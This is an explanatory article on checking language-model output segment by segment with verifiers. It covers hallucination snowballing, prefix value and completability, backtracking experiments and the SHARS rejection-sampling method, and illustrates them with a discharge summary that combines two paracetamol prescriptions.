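# Checking Generated Text Segment by Segment, and Errors That Span Several Segments

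## Writing and checking a document one segment at a time

Segment-by-segment checking is a way of producing a long text with a language model, a program trained on a large body of writing to continue the text it receives. One program, the generator, proposes a segment of the document. A second program, the verifier, judges the segment, and the generator moves on only once the verifier has approved it. A segment can be as short as a few tokens (words or pieces of words) or as long as a whole section, and some papers call it a "chunk" or "block". The verifier may be another language model or an ordinary program that looks up a figure in a database.

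The procedure suits documents such as a hospital discharge summary, which tells a patient and their regular doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines the patient should take afterwards. The summary has separate parts for diagnosis, treatment, medicines and follow-up, and a verifier can check each part against the patient's record as soon as it is written.

### One token after another

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "1 g four times a", for example, nearly all the probability goes to "day". The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so a text of K tokens takes K runs in a row (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*). The software can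 always pick the most likely token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, two runs from the same starting text may differ after a few words.

Ordinary generation only adds to the prefix, which is the text so far. It never removes a bad token, so a wrong word at position 40 stays in the input for every later position. Nothing in that input marks whether the model made up a dose or copied it correctly from the record.

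A model that writes one segment at a time can still plan ahead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, traced the internal activity of one of the company's models and reports that when the model wrote rhyming verse, candidate rhyme words were active inside it before it began the line. It also reports that once a sentence is under way, internal features that favour grammar and consistency push the model to finish it. In one case, the model changed course only after the sentence ended.

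### The loop

The basic procedure puts a gate between one segment and the next.

1. **Propose.** The generator receives the instructions, the source material and the prefix, which is empty at the start, and writes one segment.
2. **Submit.** The verifier receives the new segment, often together with the prefix and the source material, and returns a verdict. If the verdict is a score, a threshold turns it into a yes or a no.
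3. **Keep or resample.** On a yes, the segment joins the prefix. On a no, the software discards it and draws another from the same prefix, which goes back to step 2.
4. **Continue.** The generator writes the next segment from the longer prefix.
5. **Stop.** The loop ends when the document is complete, or when some segment has used up its allowance of attempts and a person has to step in.

Step 3 needs randomness, because a generator that always takes the most likely token will write the same rejected segment again from the same prefix. It also needs a generator with a fair chance of getting the segment right. Suppose that attempts are unlimited and that the verifier would approve a share A of everything the generator might write at a given point. The loop then needs 1/A draws on average, which is two when A is one half and a hundred when A is 1%. By design, the loop changes the probability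 of each segment the verifier would approve from p to p/A and reduces the probability of every other segment to zero.

This method depends on the verifier's verdicts, which can be wrong in two ways. In a false rejection, the verifier rejects a correct segment. Usually the generator then needs only one more draw, but if the verifier rejects every correct version of a segment, the document stalls at that point. In a false acceptance, the verifier accepts a segment that contains an error. The error then enters the prefix as verified text, and the generator builds on it.

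### Snowballing

The main question behind checking early is how much harm an error does once it is in the prefix. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave this effect its name. In this literature, a hallucination is a fluent statement with no basis in fact. Hallucinations were usually attributed to missing knowledge at the time, but the paper's experiments showed that some false statements arise from an earlier false statement, which they serve to justify.

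The researchers gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The last listed twelve one-way flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and no in the other two. The questions were hard to answer in a single step, yet the first token was Yes or No in 95.7% of GPT-4's answers and 98.4% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685.

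The researchers then put the false claim to the same model in a fresh session, without the answer that had led to it. When asked there whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 answered no. Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. These results show snowballing, in which an early error leads the generator to make further errors that fit with it, including errors it would not make from a clean start.

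Because every number in the first set was prime, "no" was the right reply to every follow-up question about a factor, so a model biased towards "no" would have scored well there regardless of what it had learned about arithmetic. ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its false factorisations. The questions were also designed to make a model answer too soon. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", so that the model worked through the problem before answering, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4%. Snowballing persisted in the remaining errors, though, as 55 of the 58 wrong answers contained a false claim that GPT-4 rejected when it was presented alone. Raising the temperature to 0.9, which makes less likely tokens more likely to be sampled, barely helped. GPT-4 still got 82% wrong, which suggests that resampling alone may not correct a generator that leans heavily towards the wrong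 answer.

Both models are now old, and later results are more mixed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. But models that write out their reasoning before each answer were not affected by the planted errors.

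The evidence for factual prose comes from Chakrabarti (2026), who checked long answers claim by claim against the web in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. In the smallest model of one family, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.1 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. The ratio was 1.7 at 8 billion parameters, even though the larger model made fewer unsupported claims overall. Subject matter could explain some of this, since a model that is ignorant of a topic will make repeated errors even if none of them causes the next. Chakrabarti therefore also used a stronger model to steer the weaker one away from risky tokens after the first fabrication, which removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning mode off. The case for early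 checking is therefore well supported for generators that write without reasoning first, but weaker for those that reason first, and no study in this group has measured snowballing in long factual documents written that way.

There is some direct evidence that the timing of a check matters. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies pipelines in which several language models work in sequence, each rewriting the previous one's output. Moving the same checking tools from the end of the pipeline to the handovers between stages cut the share of surviving hallucinations by 42.2 percentage points. By the last stage, the models had turned simple false facts, which a tool could have looked up, into polished conclusions. A single document written in segments is different because nobody rewrites the earlier parts, so the figure may not carry over.

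### Procedures that resemble the loop

One alternative is to write several complete drafts and keep the best. This lets the verifier see each document whole, but one bad segment means discarding the good segments in that draft too. Sinha and colleagues point out that in a long task, if each step succeeds independently with probability p, all t steps succeed with probability p to the power t. For ten segments at 90% each, that is 35%. With a verifier that never errs, a writer would need about 2.9 complete drafts on average, or 29 segments, to get one correct draft. The loop, which rewrites only the segments that fail, would need about 11 segments. These figures suggest that the loop saves writing, but they are a poor guide to how much, because real segments are not independent and real verifiers make mistakes.

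An alternative is to finish a draft and then correct it. Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, compared this with a sentence-by-sentence version of the loop. In their version, the verifier reads the text accepted so far plus the newest sentence, and a stronger model rewrites any sentence that fails. On one set of ambiguous questions, with answers from a small open model, the sentence-by-sentence method generated 64 tokens of corrections per answer, while rewriting every faulty answer in full took 117. The quality scores were equal. In a separate timing test, corrections took 3.1 seconds per question with the sentence-by-sentence method and 6.0 with full rewriting.

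Part of that saving doesn't depend on checking early, because an editor who waited for the finished draft and then rewrote only the false sentences would save about as many tokens. Only early checking can give the generator corrected text to continue from, but the experiment could not measure that benefit because the researchers cut finished answers into sentences instead of letting the generator carry on from the corrections. According to labels from their own verifier, 26% of the faulty answers on one set of questions and 49% on the other stayed wrong to the end once they had gone wrong. In the verifier's training examples, only the last sentence was ever false, so its verdicts on what follows an error deserve the least trust.

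Speculative decoding is a way to generate text faster, but it is easy to confuse with the loop because papers on it also use the terms "draft", "acceptance" and "verification". A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model whose text the user wants computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single parallel run. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the method of Leviathan and colleagues keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the small one does, in proportion to the difference.

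This method produces tokens with exactly the large model's probabilities, as an example with two possible tokens shows. Suppose the large model gives "daily" 0.6 and "weekly" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The small model drafts "daily" 80% of the time, and the test keeps three quarters of those drafts, so "daily" appears in the output 60% of the time. The rejected drafts, 20% of the total, all become "weekly". Added to the 20% that the small model drafted as "weekly", they bring its share to 40%. Leviathan and colleagues proved that this holds for any pair of models, and they measured text generation two to three times as fast.

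Speculative decoding therefore removes no errors. If the large model would write a wrong dose in one summary out of twenty, the accelerated system will do so at the same rate. The method in *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (2024) judges several drafted tokens together, but it also leaves the large model's distribution unchanged. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that many systems use a looser variant, which draws again from the large model after rejecting a drafted token and so no longer guarantees an exact match to that model's distribution. This variant still checks drafted tokens for agreement with the large model, not for truth.

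### A discharge summary with two prescriptions

Suppose the loop is writing a discharge summary for an adult of ordinary weight with a healthy liver. An early segment prescribes 1 g of paracetamol four times a day for pain. The verifier looks up the dose in the NHS's public guidance, *Paracetamol for adults*, which allows one 1 g tablet at a time and no more than four in 24 hours, so the prescription is the maximum allowed.

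Several segments later, the summary covers the patient's cold and adds a remedy that contains 500 mg of paracetamol per dose, also four times a day. This prescription is ordinary too, and such products are common. emc's *Beechams All-in-One Oral solution*, an entry in an online collection of official British medicine information, describes one with 500 mg per dose and a maximum of four doses a day.

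The first prescription comes to 4 g a day and the second to 2 g, so a patient who follows the summary takes 6 g. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen* (acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol) gives the adult maximum as 4 g a day across all medicines and warns that too much can cause severe liver damage. Neither prescription exceeds that limit by itself, so a check of each segment alone passes both.

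## What a verdict on unfinished text means

A verifier that checks a document segment by segment has to judge unfinished text. A yes can mean that the text contains no error so far, that it can still become an acceptable document, or that it probably will if the generator continues. An unfinished text can have one of these properties but not another.

### Three properties of a prefix

A prefix is error-free so far if nothing in it breaks the standard the finished text must meet. Checking this requires only the prefix and the source material.

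A prefix s is completable if at least one continuation s′ would make it an acceptable text, meaning that s followed by s′ belongs to A, the set of all acceptable texts. The definition does not depend on how likely the generator is to write s′.

The value of a prefix is the expected score of the finished text if the generator continues from that prefix. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, write it as V(x, s) = E[τ(x, y) | s], where x is the instructions, s is the prefix, y is the finished text, and τ is the scoring function. If an acceptable text scores 1 and any other text scores 0, the value is the probability that the generator ends with an acceptable text. A value function maps each prefix to its value. Rohatgi and colleagues distinguish a prefix's value from the best score that any continuation could reach, which under the same scoring is 1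 for a completable prefix and 0 for any other.

For example, suppose a patient goes home on ramipril, atorvastatin and 75 mg of aspirin, and a form must name all three medicines in at most ten words. The generator tends to add doses, so after "aspirin" only one in five of its continuations fits on the form.

| Prefix | Error-free so far | Completable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient goes home today on aspirin | yes | yes | 0.2 |
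| The patient goes home today on aspirin 75 mg | yes | no | 0 |
| The patient goes home today on warfarin | no | no | 0 |

The prefix that stops at "aspirin" leaves three words, exactly enough for "ramipril and atorvastatin". Adding "75 mg" introduces nothing false, but it leaves only one word for the two remaining medicines. A verifier that requires a value of at least 0.5 would reject all three prefixes, while one that checks only for false statements would pass two of them.

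If a prefix has a value above zero, it can still be completed into an acceptable text. If any error makes the finished text unacceptable, such a prefix must also be free of errors so far. This second inference fails when the score depends only on how the text ends, as when a maths solution is marked by its final answer.

All three definitions apply to the whole prefix, so a verifier that reads only part of it gives a narrower verdict. In the discharge summary with two paracetamol prescriptions, the prefix stops being error-free when the second prescription appears, but only a verifier that adds up the doses can detect this. Before then, the summary is completable, and its value depends on how often the generator then recommends the cold remedy.

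### Estimating value from trial continuations

A prefix has far too many possible continuations for us to compute its value exactly. The usual estimate is K/N, where N is the number of times the generator finishes the text from that prefix and K is the number of those attempts that succeed.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, point out how noisy K/N is. With the 16 continuations per prefix in their training data, its standard error is 0.125 when the true value is 0.5, so one batch might give 6 successes and the next 10. They trained a verifier to predict both the value and how reliable that prediction is. When this verifier picked the best of 16 answers to questions about images, mostly in mathematics, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a verifier trained on K/N alone.

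*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) compares this "soft" estimate with a "hard" one, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. The hard estimate uses sampling to test whether the prefix is completable. One success proves that it is, but a completable prefix can still produce a run of failures. With a value of 0.2, as in the aspirin example, there is a 17% chance that eight continuations all fail.

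Neither estimate shows whether the prefix already contains an error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifiers trained on labels for the steps of maths solutions. The labels came from people judging each step, a language model judging each step, or trial continuations. Each verifier had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The score combined accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a high score required both.

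The verifier trained on human labels scored 56.5. The one trained on the language model's labels scored 46.5, and the one trained on trial continuations scored 40.1, although the last two had more than three times as many examples. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain the 40.1 by noting that a generator can reach the right answer after a wrong step, and the wrong step is then labeled good.

When the same verifiers chose the best of eight answers, the order was reversed. The one trained on continuations led with 65.9% correct, and the one trained on human labels came last with 64.9%. The gap is small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than any verifier, at 66.2%. Still, the reversal fits the idea that the verifiers learned different things from their labels. For a discharge summary, finding the wrong step matters more. A correct follow-up plan does not make up for a wrong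 dose two sections earlier, so a value function is suitable only if the final score penalises every error in the document.

The two kinds of score also combine differently. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. A value already covers the rest of the text, so multiplying values counts the same risks several times. If the value is 0.9 after each of ten segments, the estimate for the whole document is still 0.9, but multiplying the values would give 0.35. In the experiments of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, using only the last score worked best for verifiers trained on continuations, while the product or the minimum worked better for the others.

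### What a perfect verifier saves

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise account of how much a verdict on unfinished text can help. It defines a process verifier as a function that returns 1 if a prefix can be completed into an acceptable text and 0 otherwise. The generator is a black box that takes a prefix and returns one randomly sampled next token. The task is to produce any acceptable text that the generator has some chance of writing, and the paper measures the expected number of calls to the generator this takes.

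Two theorems show that finding an acceptable text can be very hard without a process verifier, even when checking a finished text is easy. In the first, the acceptable texts are strings of D zeros and ones that contain an even number of ones. The generator chooses the first D − 1 bits by tossing a fair coin. It then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret string of D − 1 bits, when it makes the number even. The generator can therefore produce only one acceptable text, and the only way to find it is to guess the secret string. Wrong guesses give no hint, because the generator behaves the same way after all of them. There are 2^(D−1) candidates, which is 512 for D = 10 and more than 500 million for D = 30, and the number of calls to the generator grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

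The second theorem uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose some numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Each bit of the text records whether to take one of the numbers. Adding up a finished selection is quick, but finding one that works is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A perfect process verifier makes the knapsack task easy for the generator. At each position, an algorithm can try both bits and keep one that the verifier passes, which takes at most 2D trials. But for each verdict, the verifier has to solve another knapsack problem to determine whether the remaining numbers can make up the difference.

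On the task with the secret string, a verifier that follows the definition does not help at all, because it checks only whether some acceptable ending exists. One more bit can always make the number of ones even, so every prefix is completable until the last position, including those from which this generator will certainly fail. A verifier that used value would take into account whether this generator can reach an acceptable ending. Only the beginnings of the secret have a value above zero, so finding the secret would take a few dozen calls instead of half a billion.

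Botta and colleagues also calculate how many calls to the generator this saves in a simple case, where the only acceptable text is a string of D zeros and the generator picks each bit by a fair coin toss. If the verifier sees only complete texts, each attempt takes D calls and succeeds with probability 1/2^D, so the expected total is 2^D × D calls. If a perfect process verifier checks every bit as it appears, each position takes two calls on average, and the whole text takes 2D. For D = 10, the totals are 10,240 calls and 20 calls.

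The saving is so large because the verifier detects each wrong bit as soon as it appears. That depends on the task as much as on the verifier, since in other tasks there is nothing for the verifier to reject until the end.

### When a required element may come anywhere

Botta and colleagues prove that checking token by token can also change which acceptable texts appear, and how often. In their example, a text is a string of bits, and it is acceptable if it contains at least one zero. The verifier passes every prefix before the last position, because a zero can still come later. At the last position, if all the earlier bits are ones, it rejects a one, so the last bit must be a zero.

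With two bits, the acceptable texts are 00, 01 and 10. The generator on its own writes them equally often, so a fair selection would give each a probability of 1/3. The token-by-token procedure gives 00 and 01 a probability of 1/4 each and 10 a probability of 1/2, because every text that would have become 11 becomes 10 instead. With D bits, the string of ones with a single zero at the end gets 1/2^(D−1), and every other acceptable string gets 1/2^D.

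For ten fair coin tosses this distortion is tiny, since a string of nine ones is rare. It grows when the generator tends to leave out the required element, which is also when a verifier is most needed. Suppose a discharge summary of ten segments must mention a blood test due in two weeks, and each segment has a 2% chance of mentioning it, whatever the other segments contain. The verifier passes the first nine segments whether or not they mention the test, because a later segment still could. In 83% of summaries, none of the first nine does. The loop then redraws the last segment until it mentions the test, which takes 50 draws on average.

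Without a verifier, the generator would mention the blood test in only 18% of its summaries, and the first mention would fall in the last segment in only 9% of those. The loop therefore delivers a complete set of acceptable summaries, but most of them have the test put in a final segment that may be about something else. The first nine approvals carried no information about the test, because leaving it out is not an error until the text ends, so each prefix was error-free and could still be completed acceptably.

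A value function would have revealed the problem, because the value starts at 18% and falls with every segment that leaves the test out, reaching 2% before the last one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that sampling gives the right distribution if the probability of each possible next segment is proportional to the product of the generator's probability for it and the value of the resulting prefix. In the example, this puts the first mention of the test in the first segment 11% of the time and in the last segment 9% of the time, with the percentages for the other segments in between. Real value functions are approximate, and their errors can build up over a long text, so Rohatgi and colleagues add a random walk that sometimes steps backwards.

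The same distortion occurs in software that forces a model to write valid computer code or data by blocking every token that would make a valid text impossible. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the valid texts are 00000 and the sixteen five-bit strings that start with a one. A generator that tosses a fair coin for each bit should produce 00000 once in 17 valid texts. With blocking, it produces 00000 half the time, because half of all texts start with a zero and blocking then forces every remaining bit to be zero.

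Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the distortion in Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). It reached 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets and ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small sets of JSON, a common data format. They also prove that blocking gives the correct distribution only if every permitted next token has the same chance of leading to a valid text. Computing those chances exactly is intractable for grammars in general, but a rough estimate can greatly reduce the distortion. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 sample texts per grammar to predict whether a text would end up valid. Its corrections brought the output four to five times closer to the right distribution than blocking alone, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

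How much this matters depends on the use. As Botta and colleagues note, someone who wants a proof or a working program needs one good text and may not care how often each possible text appears. A hospital also needs only one good summary per patient, but the distortion makes it more likely to get a text that the generator would rarely have written by itself. A verifier that checks only whether the summary includes the blood test will not detect that the text reads badly.

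### Going back a few tokens

Replacing only the last token may not be enough to fix a prefix with a low value. Botta and colleagues therefore let the algorithm backtrack in their experiments, up to a quota of Q times, erasing B tokens (the stride) each time.

1. Draw the next token at random from the generator and add it to the text.
2. If the verifier passes the text, or if the quota is used up, return to step 1.
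3. If the verifier rejects the text, erase the last B tokens, including the new one, and reduce the quota by one.
4. Fill the B empty positions with the generator's most likely token at each point, without checking them, and return to step 1.

The algorithm stops at an end marker or at the maximum length. With B = 1 it replaces only the rejected token, but with a larger B it also removes tokens that the verifier had accepted.

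The theorems assume perfect verifiers, but each verifier in these experiments is a single neural network layer that takes the generator's internal representation of the prefix and returns a score between 0 and 1.

The first experiment used strings of 32 round and square brackets in which every bracket must close in the right order, so that "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The researchers trained a small model on such strings and used it as the generator. The model made no errors on ordinary examples, so they tested it on prompts with unusually many square brackets.

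One experiment used prefixes from which the generator had gone on to write a wrong bracket. All of these prefixes were error-free and could still be completed correctly, but when the generator tried again, it finished only 33% of them correctly, so their average value was about a third. Erasing one token before continuing raised the success rate to 37%, erasing four raised it to 59%, and erasing eight to 79%. The last valid prefix before an error was often already a bad place to continue from.

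Accuracy on these prefixes rose to 92% when the trained verifier decided when to go back, with a quota of four and a stride of six. The gain was smaller on 10,000 new unusual prompts, where errors fell from 240 without the verifier to 179 with it. Sampling in that test was limited to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Most of the gain seems to come from step 4. When the algorithm refilled the erased positions with random draws instead of the most likely tokens, it made 246 errors, about as many as with no verifier. Botta and colleagues suggest that unusual prefixes cause mistakes and that the most likely tokens make the prefix more ordinary. They also examined 225 of the remaining mistakes and found that the algorithm had already used up its quota in every case, so the verifier could no longer make it go back.

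Brackets are a useful test because whether a closing bracket is correct depends on an opening bracket that may be twenty positions earlier. The verifier can catch an incorrect closing bracket only because its input represents the whole prefix rather than just the last few tokens.

The second experiment was closer to practical work. CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, wrote test cases for a short Python function that adds an item to the end of a list. Each prompt asked for eight test cases, and the score was the number of distinct, correct test cases divided by the 800 requested across all prompts.

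| Method | Distinct, correct test cases |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling with the best settings | 66.0% |
| Best of two candidates for each line | 68.4% |
| Best of eight candidates for each line | 55.9% |
| Backtracking with random verdicts | 66.3% |
| Backtracking with the trained verifier | 71.4% |
| Backtracking with an exact, rule-based verifier | 71.9% |

Backtracking with the trained verifier needed only 3% more calls to the generator than ordinary sampling, while choosing the best of eight candidates for each line needed more than three times as many. The trained verifier did almost as well as the exact one, so a better verifier would have raised the score little here. The generator was probably the main limit. A larger quota of ten lowered the score slightly, to 69.2%, and Botta and colleagues suspect that unnecessary rewriting gives the model more chances to make a mistake. For a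 similar reason, backtracking worked better when only very low verifier scores triggered it. Rejecting a text when its score fell below 0.1 gave the 71.4% in the table, while a threshold of 0.5 gave 67.6%.

The gain of 5.4 points is not firmly established, because the experiment covers one simple function and the standard error on the ordinary sampling score is 4.2 points. The result was clearer when the function had a misleading name, such as "add", because ordinary sampling fell to 60.6% while backtracking stayed at 71.0%.

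### Judging part of a sentence against a source

Brackets and test cases have exact rules. The nearest equivalent for ordinary prose is checking whether a source document supports the text. Researchers say that a source entails a statement if someone who reads the source would conclude that the statement is true. Models that judge entailment normally learn from complete sentences, so they are poorly suited to unfinished ones.

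*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition of entailment to prefixes. A source entails a prefix if the prefix may have a sensible completion that the source would entail. This is completability, with support from the source as the standard. The labels in the dataset, however, record whether the prefix is error-free so far. Every prefix that stops before the first unsupported phrase is labeled as entailed, and every prefix that includes the whole phrase is labeled as not entailed. Prefixes that stop in the middle of the phrase are left out because the data did not determine their labels. In ordinary prose, the definition and the labels should nearly always agree, since a sentence with no errors so far can usually still end truthfully. They would disagree on a text like the ten-word form, where "aspirin 75 mg" is true but leaves too little room to complete the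 form correctly.

The researchers built two test sets from existing collections of summaries. For RAGTruthPrefixes, they used summaries by language models in which people had marked the unsupported words. They took each sentence separately and cut it at different points, which gave about 210,000 prefixes, 8% of them unsupported. For SummEditsPrefixes, they used pairs of news summaries, one faithful and one that a language model had altered in a single place, and treated the words that differed as the error. This set has 8,910 prefixes from 25 documents, and half of the prefixes are unsupported.

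They then trained MiniTruePrefixes, a model with 1 billion parameters, on prefixes of other summaries. GPT-4 had marked the unsupported phrase in some of these summaries and inserted a subtle one in others. They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of flagged prefixes that are unsupported with the share of unsupported prefixes that the model flags. It scored 47.6 on RAGTruthPrefixes, compared with 33.3 for the best comparable model trained on full sentences, and 78.1 on SummEditsPrefixes, compared with 72.9.

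The two sets of scores can't be compared directly, because a program that flagged every prefix would get an F1 of 67 on SummEditsPrefixes, where half the prefixes are unsupported, and only 14 on RAGTruthPrefixes. The 47.6 on RAGTruthPrefixes is therefore the more impressive result, although a verifier with that score would still make many false acceptances, false rejections or both.

Detection is weakest early in a sentence. For prefixes covering less than a third of their sentence, F1 was 27.0, up from 4.9 before the model was trained on prefixes. Presumably, few errors are complete this early, which by itself lowers F1. Lack of context seems to explain little of the weakness. Harary and colleagues examined 30 unsupported prefixes the model had passed and found only one that was too short to judge. Ten others shared many words with the source, which apparently led the model to classify them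 as supported. Among 30 supported prefixes the model had rejected, four were too short to judge and 13 required an inference the model did not make.

Even an imperfect verifier of this kind improved summaries. At each step, the software checked the most likely next tokens and lowered the probability of any that would make the prefix more likely unsupported than supported. The method was tested on two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/DM, and a larger entailment model estimated the share of sentences in each summary that the article supported. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator, this share rose from 81.5% to 87.0% on XSum and from 87.9% to 90.8% on CNN/DM, and each summary took about 1.4 times as long to generate. A 3-billion-parameter generator with the verifier scored 82.4% on XSum, slightly above the larger generator without it. The model used for scoring may make some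 of the same errors as the verifier, since both are entailment models, but ratings by GPT-4.1 also rose.

An older method, lookahead, finishes the summary for each candidate token and judges the complete result, which amounts to estimating the value from a single continuation. With a 1-billion-parameter generator on XSum, it scored 70.9% and took 114 seconds per summary. Judging the prefix directly with the same entailment model scored 72.4% in about 5 seconds, and using MiniTruePrefixes raised the score to 74.8%. Harary and colleagues suggest that lookahead does worse because the guessed ending often contains an error, which then counts against an error-free prefix. A single continuation gives a very noisy estimate of value, so the comparison does not show that a good estimate would do worse than judging the prefix directly.

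Neither RAGTruthPrefixes nor SummEditsPrefixes tests relations between sentences. RAGTruthPrefixes takes each sentence out of its summary and compares it with the source, so the model is never given the preceding sentences. Each summary in SummEditsPrefixes has one altered phrase, which is an error because the source does not support it, regardless of what else is in the summary.

For reported facts, this gap is smaller than it looks. If a consistent source entails each of two sentences, it also entails both together, so they cannot contradict each other. Permissions do not combine this way, since official guidance allows each of the two paracetamol prescriptions but not both together. Neither test set was built to contain such errors, so a high F1 on them is no evidence that a verifier would catch the second prescription, even if it read the whole summary up to that point.

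## Resampling, rewriting and stopping: procedures and results

After a verifier rejects a segment, the software can discard it and draw another, have a model rewrite it, leave it out and carry on, or stop writing. Drawing again takes many attempts if most of what the generator would write at that point is wrong. The quality of a rewrite is limited by the model that writes it. Leaving a segment out can damage the text around it. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) warn that removing false claims from a finished text can make it incoherent. Stopping gives the reader less than they asked for, and sometimes nothing.

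### Testing a sentence against the model's own answers

*Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARS, a procedure that combines all these options. SHARS tests each claim by questioning the model itself, so it needs no database or web search. Papernotes' online summary of the same title describes the steps and gives the results.

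1. **Write.** The generator writes one sentence.
2. **Split.** The verifier breaks the sentence into separate factual claims and pairs each with the person or thing it is about, so that "she was born in Leeds" keeps its subject.
3. **Question.** For each claim, the verifier writes questions that the claim would answer, such as "Where was she born?", and the model answers each one several times.
4. **Score.** The verifier measures how much the answers to each question disagree and averages this over the questions. If the average exceeds a threshold, it rejects the claim.
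5. **Keep, rewrite or drop.** If every claim passes, the sentence joins the prefix. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from those claims. If none pass, the software drops the sentence.
6. **Continue or stop.** The generator writes the next sentence. After a set number of sentences in a row with no claim that passes, SHARS abstains, which means that it ends the text there. The reader then gets a partial answer, or none if this happens at the start.

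The measure in step 4 is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that variation in the tokens is a poor sign of error, because many wordings can express one answer. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" belong to the same group. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the entropy as H = −Σ p log p, summed over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. SHARS adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting them.

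If nine answers out of ten mean Leeds and one means York, the entropy with natural logarithms is −(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1), or about 0.33. Other sets of ten answers give other values:

| Answers to "Where was she born?" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Leeds 10 | 0 |
| Leeds 9, York 1 | 0.33 |
| Leeds 4, York 3, Hull 2, Bath 1 | 1.28 |
| Ten different towns | 2.30 |

With a threshold of 0.6, for example, the verifier would accept the claim in the first two cases and reject it in the others.

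An entropy of zero means that the answers agree, but they can all be false. Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, point out that methods based on repeated sampling become ineffective when a model gives the same false answer with high confidence. The measure can also reject true claims. If a chemist studied at both Leeds and Oxford, half the answers to "Where did she study?" may name one university and half the other. The entropy is then 0.69, though every answer is correct. SHARS reduces this problem by asking the model to list every valid answer each time.

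Papernotes rates the verifier by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give 50%. The SHARS verifier reached 72.9% on biographies, compared with 66.2% for semantic entropy without the changes. A true claim looks more suspicious than a false one in about a quarter of such pairs, so many of the verdicts the procedure relies on are wrong.

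### What SHARS gains and what it costs

The main test used FActScore, a benchmark in which a model writes biographies. It splits each one into separate claims and checks every claim against a reference source. Precision is the share of claims that the source supports. These are the figures that Papernotes gives for Qwen3-32B, an open model, with no limit on length:

| Method | Response rate | Unsupported claims | Supported claims | Precision |
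|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 99.5% | 8.8 | 9.7 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 4.9 | 8.4 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, set for information | 92.9% | 4.2 | 11.7 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, set for precision | 82.4% | 3.1 | 11.1 | 78.4% |

Self-Endorse, the strongest of the earlier methods in the comparison, also checks a model's claims for self-consistency.

A system can raise its precision by writing less or by declining hard questions. SHARS's answers contained more supported claims than ordinary answers, so it did not simply write less. It did decline more questions. Even if ordinary generation got nothing right on the extra questions that SHARS declined, excluding them would raise ordinary generation's average precision from 52.4% to only about 56% at the first SHARS setting and 63% at the second. Declining questions can therefore explain only part of the gain, and the rest must come from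 what SHARS does to the answers it gives.

But declining questions reduces the total amount of information. If the counts in the table are averages over answered questions, the stricter setting produces about 9.1 supported claims per question asked, slightly fewer than the 9.7 from ordinary generation. The more permissive setting produces about 10.9.

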